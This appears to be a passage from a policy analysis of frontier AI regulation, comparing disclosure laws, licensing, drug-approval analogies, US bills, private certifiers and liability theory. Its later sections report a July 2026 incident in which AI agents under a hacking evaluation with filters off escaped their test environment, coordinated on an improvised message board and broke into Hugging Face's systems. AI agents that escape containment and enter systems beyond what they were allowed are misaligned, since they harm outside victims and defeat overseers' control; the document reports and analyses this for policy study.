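| Disclosure | Publish its safety plan and report serious incidents | Nothing | California, New York and Illinois |
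| Registration | File details of a model or service | An incomplete filing | China's algorithm filing |
| Notification | Tell the authority about a model by a deadline | Nothing at that point, though closer supervision may follow | The EU AI Act |
| Advance access | Hand over the model for testing before release | Release without access, but not release after a bad result | None; the United States has a voluntary scheme |
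| Approval of a model | Show that the model is safe enough | The release of that model | China's security assessment |
| Licence or charter for a company | Meet continuing conditions on how it works | The company's right to do the work at all | None |

California, New York and Illinois are on the first step, and none of them can refuse a release. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits. CSIS found that legislators removed similar requirements from the California and New York bills.

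The EU AI Act gives regulators more power, but mostly after a model is released. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model reaches 10^25 training operations (a tenth of California's threshold) or it becomes clear that the model will. The Commission can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. It doesn't need the Commission's consent to release the model, and the Act doesn't require outside evaluators. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers and make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

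China has the strongest power over release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service offered to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China can block a service's release by withholding registration. But much of the assessment concerns content, including political content that the state forbids, and the measures exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. A developer could therefore train a model with dangerous hacking abilities and use it internally without going through this process.

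### A licence for the data centre, the training and the release

Smith, a policy analyst at the research organisation RAND, divides the making of a frontier model into three stages and suggests that each could need its own licence. He uses Microsoft and OpenAI as his example, because OpenAI trained ChatGPT on computers Microsoft supplied.

Microsoft would first need a licence to host frontier training in its data centres. The conditions at this stage would mainly concern security, because a foreign government could steal an unreleased model from a badly protected site. They might require secure buildings and approved hardware.

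OpenAI would then apply for a licence to train a frontier model in one of those data centres. It would have to limit access to the weights, guard against disloyal staff and test the model's abilities regularly during training. In the shipping example, such tests might reveal the model's hacking skills months before any customer could use them, giving the developer time to build better screening.

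Once the model was ready, OpenAI would apply for a licence to release it. The company would have to show that the model behaved safely and that any problems found in testing had been dealt with. After release, OpenAI would keep testing the model and might have to monitor users' requests and the model's answers. Smith expects many models to show new abilities or weaknesses after release, however carefully the developer has tested them.

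A developer that must meet conditions to keep a licence can presumably lose it by breaking them, though Smith doesn't set out a procedure for withdrawing one. If Microsoft lost its data-centre licence, it could host no new frontier training. If OpenAI lost the training licence for a model, it would have to stop work on that model. Losing the release licence would force OpenAI to cut off its customers, but wouldn't affect copies of any weights it had already published.

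Smith also considers a single licence, needed only for release, with the authority reviewing how the developer had trained the model. This would be simpler to run. But the authority might not examine the model until it was finished, and a refusal would leave it on the developer's servers, where staff could still use it and spies could steal it. Like any rule that applies only at release, this licence would also have done little about the break-in at Hugging Face. A training licence could have set containment conditions that OpenAI would have had to meet before those agents ran.

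### How drug approval works

Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* reports that Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, argues that AI companies should have to meet public terms before they do business, as banks, drug makers and nuclear operators do. Drug approval is a useful comparison because new drugs and new AI models can both have effects that their makers did not expect.

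An American company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test it on people, and can start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. The first trials usually involve a few dozen people, and later ones involve hundreds and then often thousands, so a serious side effect should show up before many people have taken the drug.

If the trials go well, the company applies to sell the drug for a particular use. It has to show that the drug works and is safe enough for that use. The FDA aims to decide a standard application in 10 to 12 months. After approval, the company must report side effects. The FDA can withdraw approval after offering the company a hearing, and the health secretary can suspend approval immediately if the drug is an imminent hazard.

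Smith's scheme similarly requires permission before the risky work starts, evidence before release and monitoring afterwards. A developer could also copy the gradual trials by giving a model to a few vetted testers before opening access to millions of users. But a ten-month review would be very slow for an industry that releases new models every few months, and Smith thinks speed may be the most important quality in an AI regulator.

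The evidence would also be weaker. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the FDA can be about 95 per cent confident that the effect occurs in fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. An AI licensing authority couldn't show in the same way that a model's release was this unlikely to cause a disaster, because it couldn't repeat the release 3,000 times. It would have to test for the abilities that a disaster would require, and judge how likely it was that someone would use them or that the model would use them by itself. AI licensing could therefore follow the procedure used for drug approval, but couldn't meet an equivalent standard of proof.

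American drug law also shows why the default matters when a regulator runs out of time. Under a 1938 law, a company could normally sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey began holding up the sedative thalidomide by repeatedly asking for more evidence, while the drug was causing severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval, however long it took.

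### What the American proposals would let officials refuse

Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing regime for advanced AI models in 2023. Their later bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is weaker. It would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that released a system without complying would owe a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

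The department would run classified tests, including attempts by expert teams to get round a model's safeguards, and would give the developer a report. But the bill gives it no power to block a release because of the results, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that failed every test. The programme is meant to gather evidence for stronger rules, and within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including any licensing requirements it recommended.

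The bill counts anyone who takes steps to start a training run as a developer, so the duty to take part in testing could apply before release, while a model was still in training. That could help with an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, although the department could only recommend ways to contain a model.

LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists two cosponsors for the bill and no action since it was referred to a Senate committee in September 2025. In September 2026, after the break-in, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes them as writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, responded to the wider calls for regulation by saying that Congress should not smother American innovation.

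Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* defines a frontier model by what it can do, with no computing threshold. At least 21 days before putting such a model on the market, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) everything needed to run it, including the weights. The developer would also have to enter the model in a public registry. The bill would make NSA access mandatory but not testing, although *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes the arrangement as mandatory testing. The NSA would send the developer guidance, which the developer could ignore.

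The 21 days also differ from the FDA's old 60 because the NSA, unlike the FDA, could not object before the time ran out. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) adds that release would not depend on the NSA finishing its tests, and that the bill leaves open what happens if the NSA needs longer. The bill would mainly change present policy by making access compulsory, since a presidential order of June 2026 already invites companies to offer it up to 30 days before release.

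A developer that refused access would have seven days to comply, and would then be fined at least 100,000 dollars a day. At that minimum, a year of refusal would cost 36.5 million dollars, or about 0.03 per cent of the cash Anthropic held at the end of June. To comply late, the developer would have to both hand over the model and withdraw it, and it cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights. King & Spalding thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends in January 2027.

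Warner also introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would create an AI Safety Board. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* names the Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim as his partners. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and the Republican Ted Cruz objected. Warner has promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

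Cruz was drafting his own bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Reuters reporting relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, while the company could challenge the decision in federal court. As under the 1938 drug law, a developer could go ahead unless officials stopped it. This power is still stronger than any in Warner's Secure AI Act or the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text, and the talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

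### A charter for every AI company

The National AI Charter Act, which the Democratic representative Pramila Jayapal outlined on 1 October 2026, would reach the top step. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Swenson, 2026), the announcement from Jayapal's office, compares the charter to those held by national banks and the release tests to those for nuclear materials. Her office argues that AI harms can spread too fast for later enforcement to stop them, and that fines neither repair the damage nor deter companies from repeating it.

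Under the plan described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve smaller ones. Companies would need reapproval every ten years, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Before releasing a high-risk system, a company would have to prove it safe in a government testing facility and get federal approval. Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown, and a company that broke the terms of its charter could lose it.

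Most of the safety benefit would come from approving individual systems. Ten-year charter renewals are too infrequent to deal with new models, and they would require Congress to judge each large developer when it has not yet managed to pass a general law on frontier safety. The threat of losing a charter could be a strong deterrent, but officials might hesitate to close a company that many businesses depended on.

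Much of the plan also has little to do with irreversible harm. A company could not own both AI infrastructure and AI systems, and Jayapal has confirmed that Amazon Web Services would have to give up one (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). Boards would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate. These rules address the concentration of power, which also troubles supporters of an AI commons. They may be good policy, but someone could accept the whole argument for testing frontier models first and still reject them. That argument also gives little reason to license every AI company, and the framework doesn't yet define "AI company".

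Jayapal has published a framework but not introduced a bill. The other proposals will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will by then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans to pass a licensing law. If President Trump vetoed it, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him. Trump prefers companies to police themselves, and *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the heads of the leading companies signed a largely voluntary accord with him in September.

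A weaker law is more likely to pass. Cruz told reporters that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee Cruz now chairs, published a framework in October. Under it, independent auditors would verify that developers met federal safeguards before releasing the most dangerous models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. If a developer could not release a model until it passed the audit, private auditors would in effect be approving models under public standards.

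## Proposals that combine the three models

Several recent proposals, including Senator Cantwell's framework, mix public and private powers because lawsuits can't undo a disaster and victims would get no compensation from licensing alone. The table compares four designs.

| Design | Who sets the standard | Who checks | What a developer gains | What a developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private certifiers with a liability shield | Private bodies that the government authorises | The same bodies, every year | Protection from lawsuits over other people's misuse | Losing that protection |
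| Private regulators that compete | The government sets the results it wants; private regulators write the detailed rules | The private regulators, under government supervision | Good standing with the government, and a choice of regulator | Penalties for operating without a regulator |
| One industry-funded body | The body, under federal supervision | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Predictable tests | Exclusion from the US market, once the tests become compulsory |
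| Public standards with a power to stop a model | Congress and the Commerce Department | Outside auditors | Freedom to release a model without prior approval | An order to halt the model |

### What a safety rule does to a lawsuit

Any design that keeps both rules and lawsuits must settle how each affects the other. American courts already treat a breach of a safety law as strong evidence of negligence, which can make a weak rule much more effective. Suppose a rule required the $30 million account screening in the shipping example, and the only penalty for ignoring it was California's maximum fine of $1 million. A developer would save $29 million by paying the fine. But without the screening there is a 3 per cent chance of a $2 billion attack. If the breach also means that the developer would lose in court after an attack, its expected damages are $60 million, so it buys the screening.

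How far compliance should protect a developer from liability is more contentious. American courts normally accept compliance as evidence of care, but a jury can still decide that a careful company would have done more. According to Dean Ball in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, many states have gone further and give companies a defence if a federal regulator approved their product or the product met federal standards. A legislature could also choose a rebuttable presumption, under which the court assumes a compliant developer took reasonable care unless the claimant proves otherwise.

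These choices matter most when the official standard has a gap. Suppose it omits account screening, which costs $30 million, but a court would consider a developer careless for not using it. If compliance with the standard is only evidence, the developer still faces $60 million in expected damages, so it buys the screening. If compliance is a full defence, the developer faces no damages and doesn't buy it. If compliance creates a presumption that claimants could overcome one time in three, the developer would expect to pay $20 million, which is still less than the cost of screening.

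A full defence therefore gives developers no reason to do more than the standard requires, and a strong reason to lobby for an undemanding one. It offers certainty, and it can persuade companies to join a voluntary scheme. But Shavell argued for combining regulation with liability because each makes up for the other's weaknesses, and a full defence stops lawsuits from correcting a regulator's mistakes.

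### Private certifiers and a liability shield

Ball's proposal, published in April 2025, would protect certified developers from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing their models. A government commission would license private certifiers that had technical expertise and were independent of the industry. Each certifier would write its own safety and security standards and audit its clients every year. Developers could choose whether to seek certification. A certified developer would lose its protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the certifier withdrew its certificate.

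Ball thinks courts are badly suited to handling misuse of a general-purpose technology. The victims of a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he would treat AI models the same way. Courts usually ask whether a company could have foreseen the harm, but almost any human activity is a foreseeable use of machine intelligence. He also cites estimates that victims receive only about half of the money American courts award in tort cases, compared with 85 per cent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. That comparison is a better argument for a compensation fund than for a liability shield, but Ball doesn't propose a fund.

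The shield wouldn't cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. Ball mentions a model that escapes during internal use and injures outsiders, so Hugging Face could still sue over a break-in like the one in July 2026. The shield also doesn't seem to cover an agent that steals from a bank account while carrying out an innocent request, because the customer hasn't misused the agent. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

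The shipping firms would do much worse. An intruder misused the model, so a certified developer would owe them nothing unless its screening was bad enough to count as gross negligence. Ball suggests legislators could limit the full shield to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, developers could have a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. The firms could then bring a claim if enough of their $2 billion loss counted as property damage.

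Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, the commission could revoke the licence of a certifier that ignores its clients' failures, and all of its clients, including the careful ones, would then lose their shields. This threat may be less credible than Ball hopes. There are so few frontier developers that most might use the same certifier, and the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence because that would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once.

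In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht supports the general approach but doubts it would work when the stakes are highest. A company that believes it is about to release a world-changing system may not worry about lawsuits and could leave the scheme. The government would then have to step in before release, and it might lack the necessary expertise because it had left the routine work to private certifiers. Leicht also expects pressure to exempt models that matter to national security. He points out that developers will join only while they fear lawsuits, so the scheme gives politicians a reason to leave bad liability law in place.

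Ball wrote as a fellow of three policy organisations, not for a developer, though developers would benefit most from the shield. He could address part of Leicht's objection by making certification compulsory, as the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes.

### A register and a market for regulators

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes requiring developers to register a model before deploying it, because governments know so little about frontier models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, the model's size and training data, how they tested it and what risks they know about, but the model wouldn't have to pass any test.

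Business customers would face penalties for buying an unregistered model, much as employers do for hiring someone without checking their right to work. This would let the government stop a model quickly. If one developer discovered a dangerous ability in its model that rivals' models might share, officials could suspend those models' registrations, and customers would legally have to stop using them. Hadfield suggests that customers' software might check the register every time it called a model. Suspension would not stop a criminal who had downloaded the weights.

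She would register AI agents too, so that anyone harmed by one, such as someone whose bank account it emptied, could find a person or company to sue.

Hadfield developed the other half of her proposal, called regulatory markets, with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set the required results, for example that a model must not make a terrorist more likely to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Private regulators would work out which tests and safeguards could achieve those results. Every covered company would have to hire a private regulator and follow its rules, and the government could suspend or withdraw the licence of a regulator that failed to achieve the required results.

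Competition is meant to make regulation better as well as cheaper. Nobody yet knows how to test frontier models reliably, and private regulators could raise money from investors to develop new methods. They would also want to please their clients, but Hadfield argues that the risk of losing their licence, and with it all their business, would limit this temptation. She thinks private regulators would probably be no easier for the industry to capture than public ones.

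It would often be hard to tell whether a regulator had failed. For self-driving cars, the government could count crashes, but AI catastrophes are too rare to count. If a lax regulator's clients together created a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, the regulator would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped to get from the private sector.

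Hadfield accepts that the scheme depends entirely on how well the government supervises the regulators. She expects this to be easier than supervising developers directly, partly because there would probably be fewer regulators than companies. Having fewer regulators than companies is less likely at the frontier, where there are so few developers. Anthropic, which Clark helped to found, would be one of the companies choosing a regulator.

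### A regulator that the industry pays for

Hadfield contrasts her proposal with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules for its members, subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. FINRA can also fine, suspend or expel members, and an expelled firm has to leave the business. It has no competitors, so brokers can't switch to a more lenient regulator.

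In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He suggests that the industry provide most of the money, and that the board include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. The body would identify frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of tests. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved effective, a frontier model from any country would have to pass it before release in the United States, which would amount to licensing each model.

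Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the risks became serious enough. This is an advantage because rivals who agreed among themselves to slow down might break antitrust law.

This design most resembles a commons of the four, because the developers would pay for a system of rules they had helped to shape. But most of the people at risk would be outsiders, a weakness that Ostrom's fisheries avoided. Hassabis's own company would be among those consulted about the first tests. He wants the body to write its own secret tests later, so that developers can't train their models to pass them.

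The small number of developers makes independence harder. FINRA has about 3,000 member firms, so it can risk offending any one of them. If eight developers shared an AI regulator's costs equally, each would provide an eighth of its budget, and any of them could threaten to leave while the scheme was voluntary. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy argue that whether such a body works will depend on details like these. They recommend separating the people who write the standards from those who run the tests. They also note that testing frontier models would uncover national security secrets, which FINRA has never had to handle.

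The Trump administration also considered a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan. Wall Street firms wanted to reduce the risk of AI-assisted hacking, while developers wanted the government to be more consistent. Officials had just used export controls against Anthropic and asked OpenAI for significant changes to its Sol model before release, moves that both companies considered excessive. The plan would have given the two industries a larger part in setting safety standards, but it was unclear who would fund the regulator or what tests it would require.

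The White House was already divided over government review of AI models. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks had persuaded him in May to drop a planned order on the subject, which annoyed Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Officials later circulated a draft order to create the new regulator, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

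### A narrow power to stop a model

Under the last design, a developer can release a model without permission but must meet public standards, and the government can intervene in an emergency. The Republican representative Jay Obernolte introduced a bill of this kind, the FRONTIER Act, in June 2026. It has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would require developers to report incidents, keep assessing the safety of their models and undergo independent audits. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict work on a model if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

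Such an order could cover development and internal use as well as release, so it might have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, but only if the secretary had found out in time and considered the danger catastrophic. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Democratic representative Ted Lieu plans to promote, would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents. The shutdown would come too late to prevent the first harm but might limit the damage.

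Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill with a more restricted power, which Anthropic has sent to members of Congress. The framework behind it covers only developers that build very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or have a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. They would have to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of any kind the bill lists.

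The government could stop a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon do over $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

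These limits would still leave a lot to the judge. The attack on the shipping firms would cause more than $1 billion in damage, but beforehand it had only a 3 per cent chance of happening, and the judge would have to decide whether that was a foreseeable, near-term risk. Going to court first protects a developer from officials who act on weak evidence or for political reasons. It also takes time, though judges can issue temporary orders quickly. The 72 hours allowed to evaluators may be a bigger problem if an agent is already attacking other companies.

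Anthropic has an interest in restricting this power after the June export controls. But the bill would also impose costs on Anthropic, and a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would probably not propose outside evaluators.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports much of the same approach. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) finds that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all want outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also favour a body that can certify compliance and limit access to models it considers too dangerous. All three run companies that can afford these tests and would gain if competitors had to take them too.

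The bipartisan Senate draft from September 2026 would go further than Anthropic's proposal by creating a duty of care. Developers would have to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. It was not clear what would count as reasonable.

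It was also unclear whether victims could sue a developer for breaching the duty. If they could, the shipping firms would have a stronger negligence claim. If only the Commerce Department could enforce the duty, the firms would have to rely on existing law. Stan reports that the negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Cruz told Everett and Gold that a committee could not consider the bill until after the November election. Trump had already suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI, because he thought existing powers were enough.

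### Federal standards and state law

Both the Senate draft and Anthropic's bill would override (preempt) some state laws. Developers could then follow one set of rules instead of separate ones for California, New York, Illinois and any state that joins them. This is a reasonable aim, because a model released on the internet reaches every state at once. But if Congress passed a weak standard, the states could no longer strengthen it. Ball's proposal would depend less on preemption, because his private certifiers could work across state lines even if only some states adopted the scheme.

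Preemption can also take away the right to sue. American tort law is mostly state law, so a clause that overrides state requirements on AI risk might block compensation claims without mentioning them. A federal law on medical devices had a similar effect. It stopped states from adding their own safety requirements, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court counted tort duties as requirements. As a result, patients could not bring most state claims over the safety of a device that the FDA had individually approved.

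Congress could prevent this by stating that victims keep their existing claims. Baker Botts says Anthropic's bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The bill would apparently leave tort law alone. The effect of the unpublished Senate draft on lawsuits is unknown.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and technology leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is supposed to adopt internal safety controls, have a team check that they work, hire an independent auditor and set up a board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't say who will choose the auditors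 or what standards they will apply.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Musk compared it to companies "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than grading only their own, according to *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall objected that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", according to *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (MercoPress, 2026). Campaigners and Democrats in Congress kept calling for stronger protections.

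Companies sometimes restrain themselves. The day before the signing, OpenAI said it was holding back its Astra 6.1 model because the model hadn't met safety standards in internal tests. But OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, independent auditors would examine a developer's safety measures, and the government could intervene if the developer ignored a catastrophic risk.

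The accord allows for tougher rules later: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Even without a new law, the accord could matter in court, because once most developers had hired outside auditors, a developer without one would look careless after an accident. But Congress would weaken this pressure if it made compliance with the accord a full defence, since each company could largely decide for itself what compliance meant.

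## Whether payment after harm can replace rules before it

The White House accord has no penalties, so for now the threat of lawsuits has to prevent much of the harm that a binding rule would prevent. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives the standard account of when that threat is enough. The answer depends on whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what liability and regulation each cost to run.

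### When a lawsuit works better than a rule

Liability works better than rules when companies know more about their risks than regulators do. A restaurant owner who must pay for fire damage will consider the old wiring and the open grill when deciding whether to buy sprinklers. A regulator who can't see such details has to write one rule for every restaurant, and it will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

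Liability can also be cheaper to run, because courts act only after somebody suffers harm. Suppose a city has 1,000 restaurants and ten fires a year. If each fire leads to a lawsuit costing $15,000, the lawsuits cost $150,000 a year. Inspecting every restaurant once a year at $200 a visit would cost $200,000, and most of the visits would be to restaurants that would not have had a fire anyway.

Regulation works better than liability when the harm exceeds what a company owns, or when the company is likely to escape a lawsuit. Victims may not sue if each of them loses only a little, if the harm appears years later, or if they can't tell who caused it.

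Using both liability and rules is generally better than using either alone, as Shavell argued in his companion model. Suppose two developers can each monitor their AI agents for $10 million, and can then build an isolated testing facility for another $40 million. The first makes modest models, for which monitoring would prevent $15 million of expected harm and the facility a further $20 million. The second makes powerful models, for which monitoring would prevent $60 million and the facility a further $100 million. Ideally both would monitor their agents, but only the second would build the facility. The regulator can't tell the two companies apart, and each expects to pay for only half the harm it causes.

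| Arrangement | Modest developer buys | Powerful developer buys | Harm prevented, minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | Nothing | Monitoring and facility | $110 million |
| A rule requiring monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring | $55 million |
| A rule requiring both | Monitoring and facility | Monitoring and facility | $95 million |
| Liability and a rule requiring monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring and facility | $115 million |

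The rule makes the modest developer do more than the diluted threat of a lawsuit would, and liability pushes the powerful developer to do more than the rule requires. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would need without lawsuits. This advantage disappears if obeying the rule is a full defence in court.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in is a useful test of the theory because OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published accounts of it. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the filters that normally block risky hacking because it wanted to see the models' full abilities. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but the agents found a way onto the internet and then into Hugging Face's systems.

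OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and found that about 700 had joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 July | The main attack takes place, including about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems |
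| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | An internal alert leads OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly takes responsibility |
| 28 July | OpenAI discloses that the agents also used four accounts on four other services |
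| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood a 91-page one |

Hugging Face was the main victim. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and advised its users to replace their access tokens. It found no tampering with the public models it hosts. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

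No one reported a physical injury. The harm was therefore small compared with the harm a similar attack on a hospital might cause, and OpenAI could easily have paid for it.

### Lawsuits without the victim

There is no public sign that Hugging Face has sued OpenAI or that OpenAI has paid it compensation. In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power to help researchers build defences, and for full records of what the agents did. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either when *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reported the request. OpenAI later tried to invest $100 million in Hugging Face, but the talks failed, and in September Nvidia announced that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion, according to Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI* (2026). The investment would not have been compensation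 in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI would have received a stake in the company in return.

Hugging Face's best claim would be for negligence, as with the escaped worm described above. OpenAI tested models that it knew could hack, with their safeguards off, and failed to notice what the models were doing. Computer-crime laws would be harder to use because they generally require someone to enter a system knowingly or intentionally, and no person told the models to enter this one. Hugging Face probably has years left to sue, but its new owner sells chips to OpenAI and may not want a legal fight with a large customer.

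Others have sued instead. On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, asked a San Francisco court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to make the company change how it develops AI. Infobae reports that lawyers told CNBC this was the first public case to seek to hold a developer responsible for an incident caused by AI systems acting by themselves. LASST argues that the break-in harmed it by forcing it to divert staff and money to explaining the incident to regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar harm as grounds to sue in 2023, in a case brought by a doctors' association, but LASST's connection to the event is remote. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

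State officials acted sooner but at first achieved less. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, telling it to preserve its records, protect staff who report wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026). The last demand resembles a licensing condition, but a letter can't compel OpenAI to comply.

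California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena around the start of October and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses the company of unfair and deceptive business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which in California law is harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

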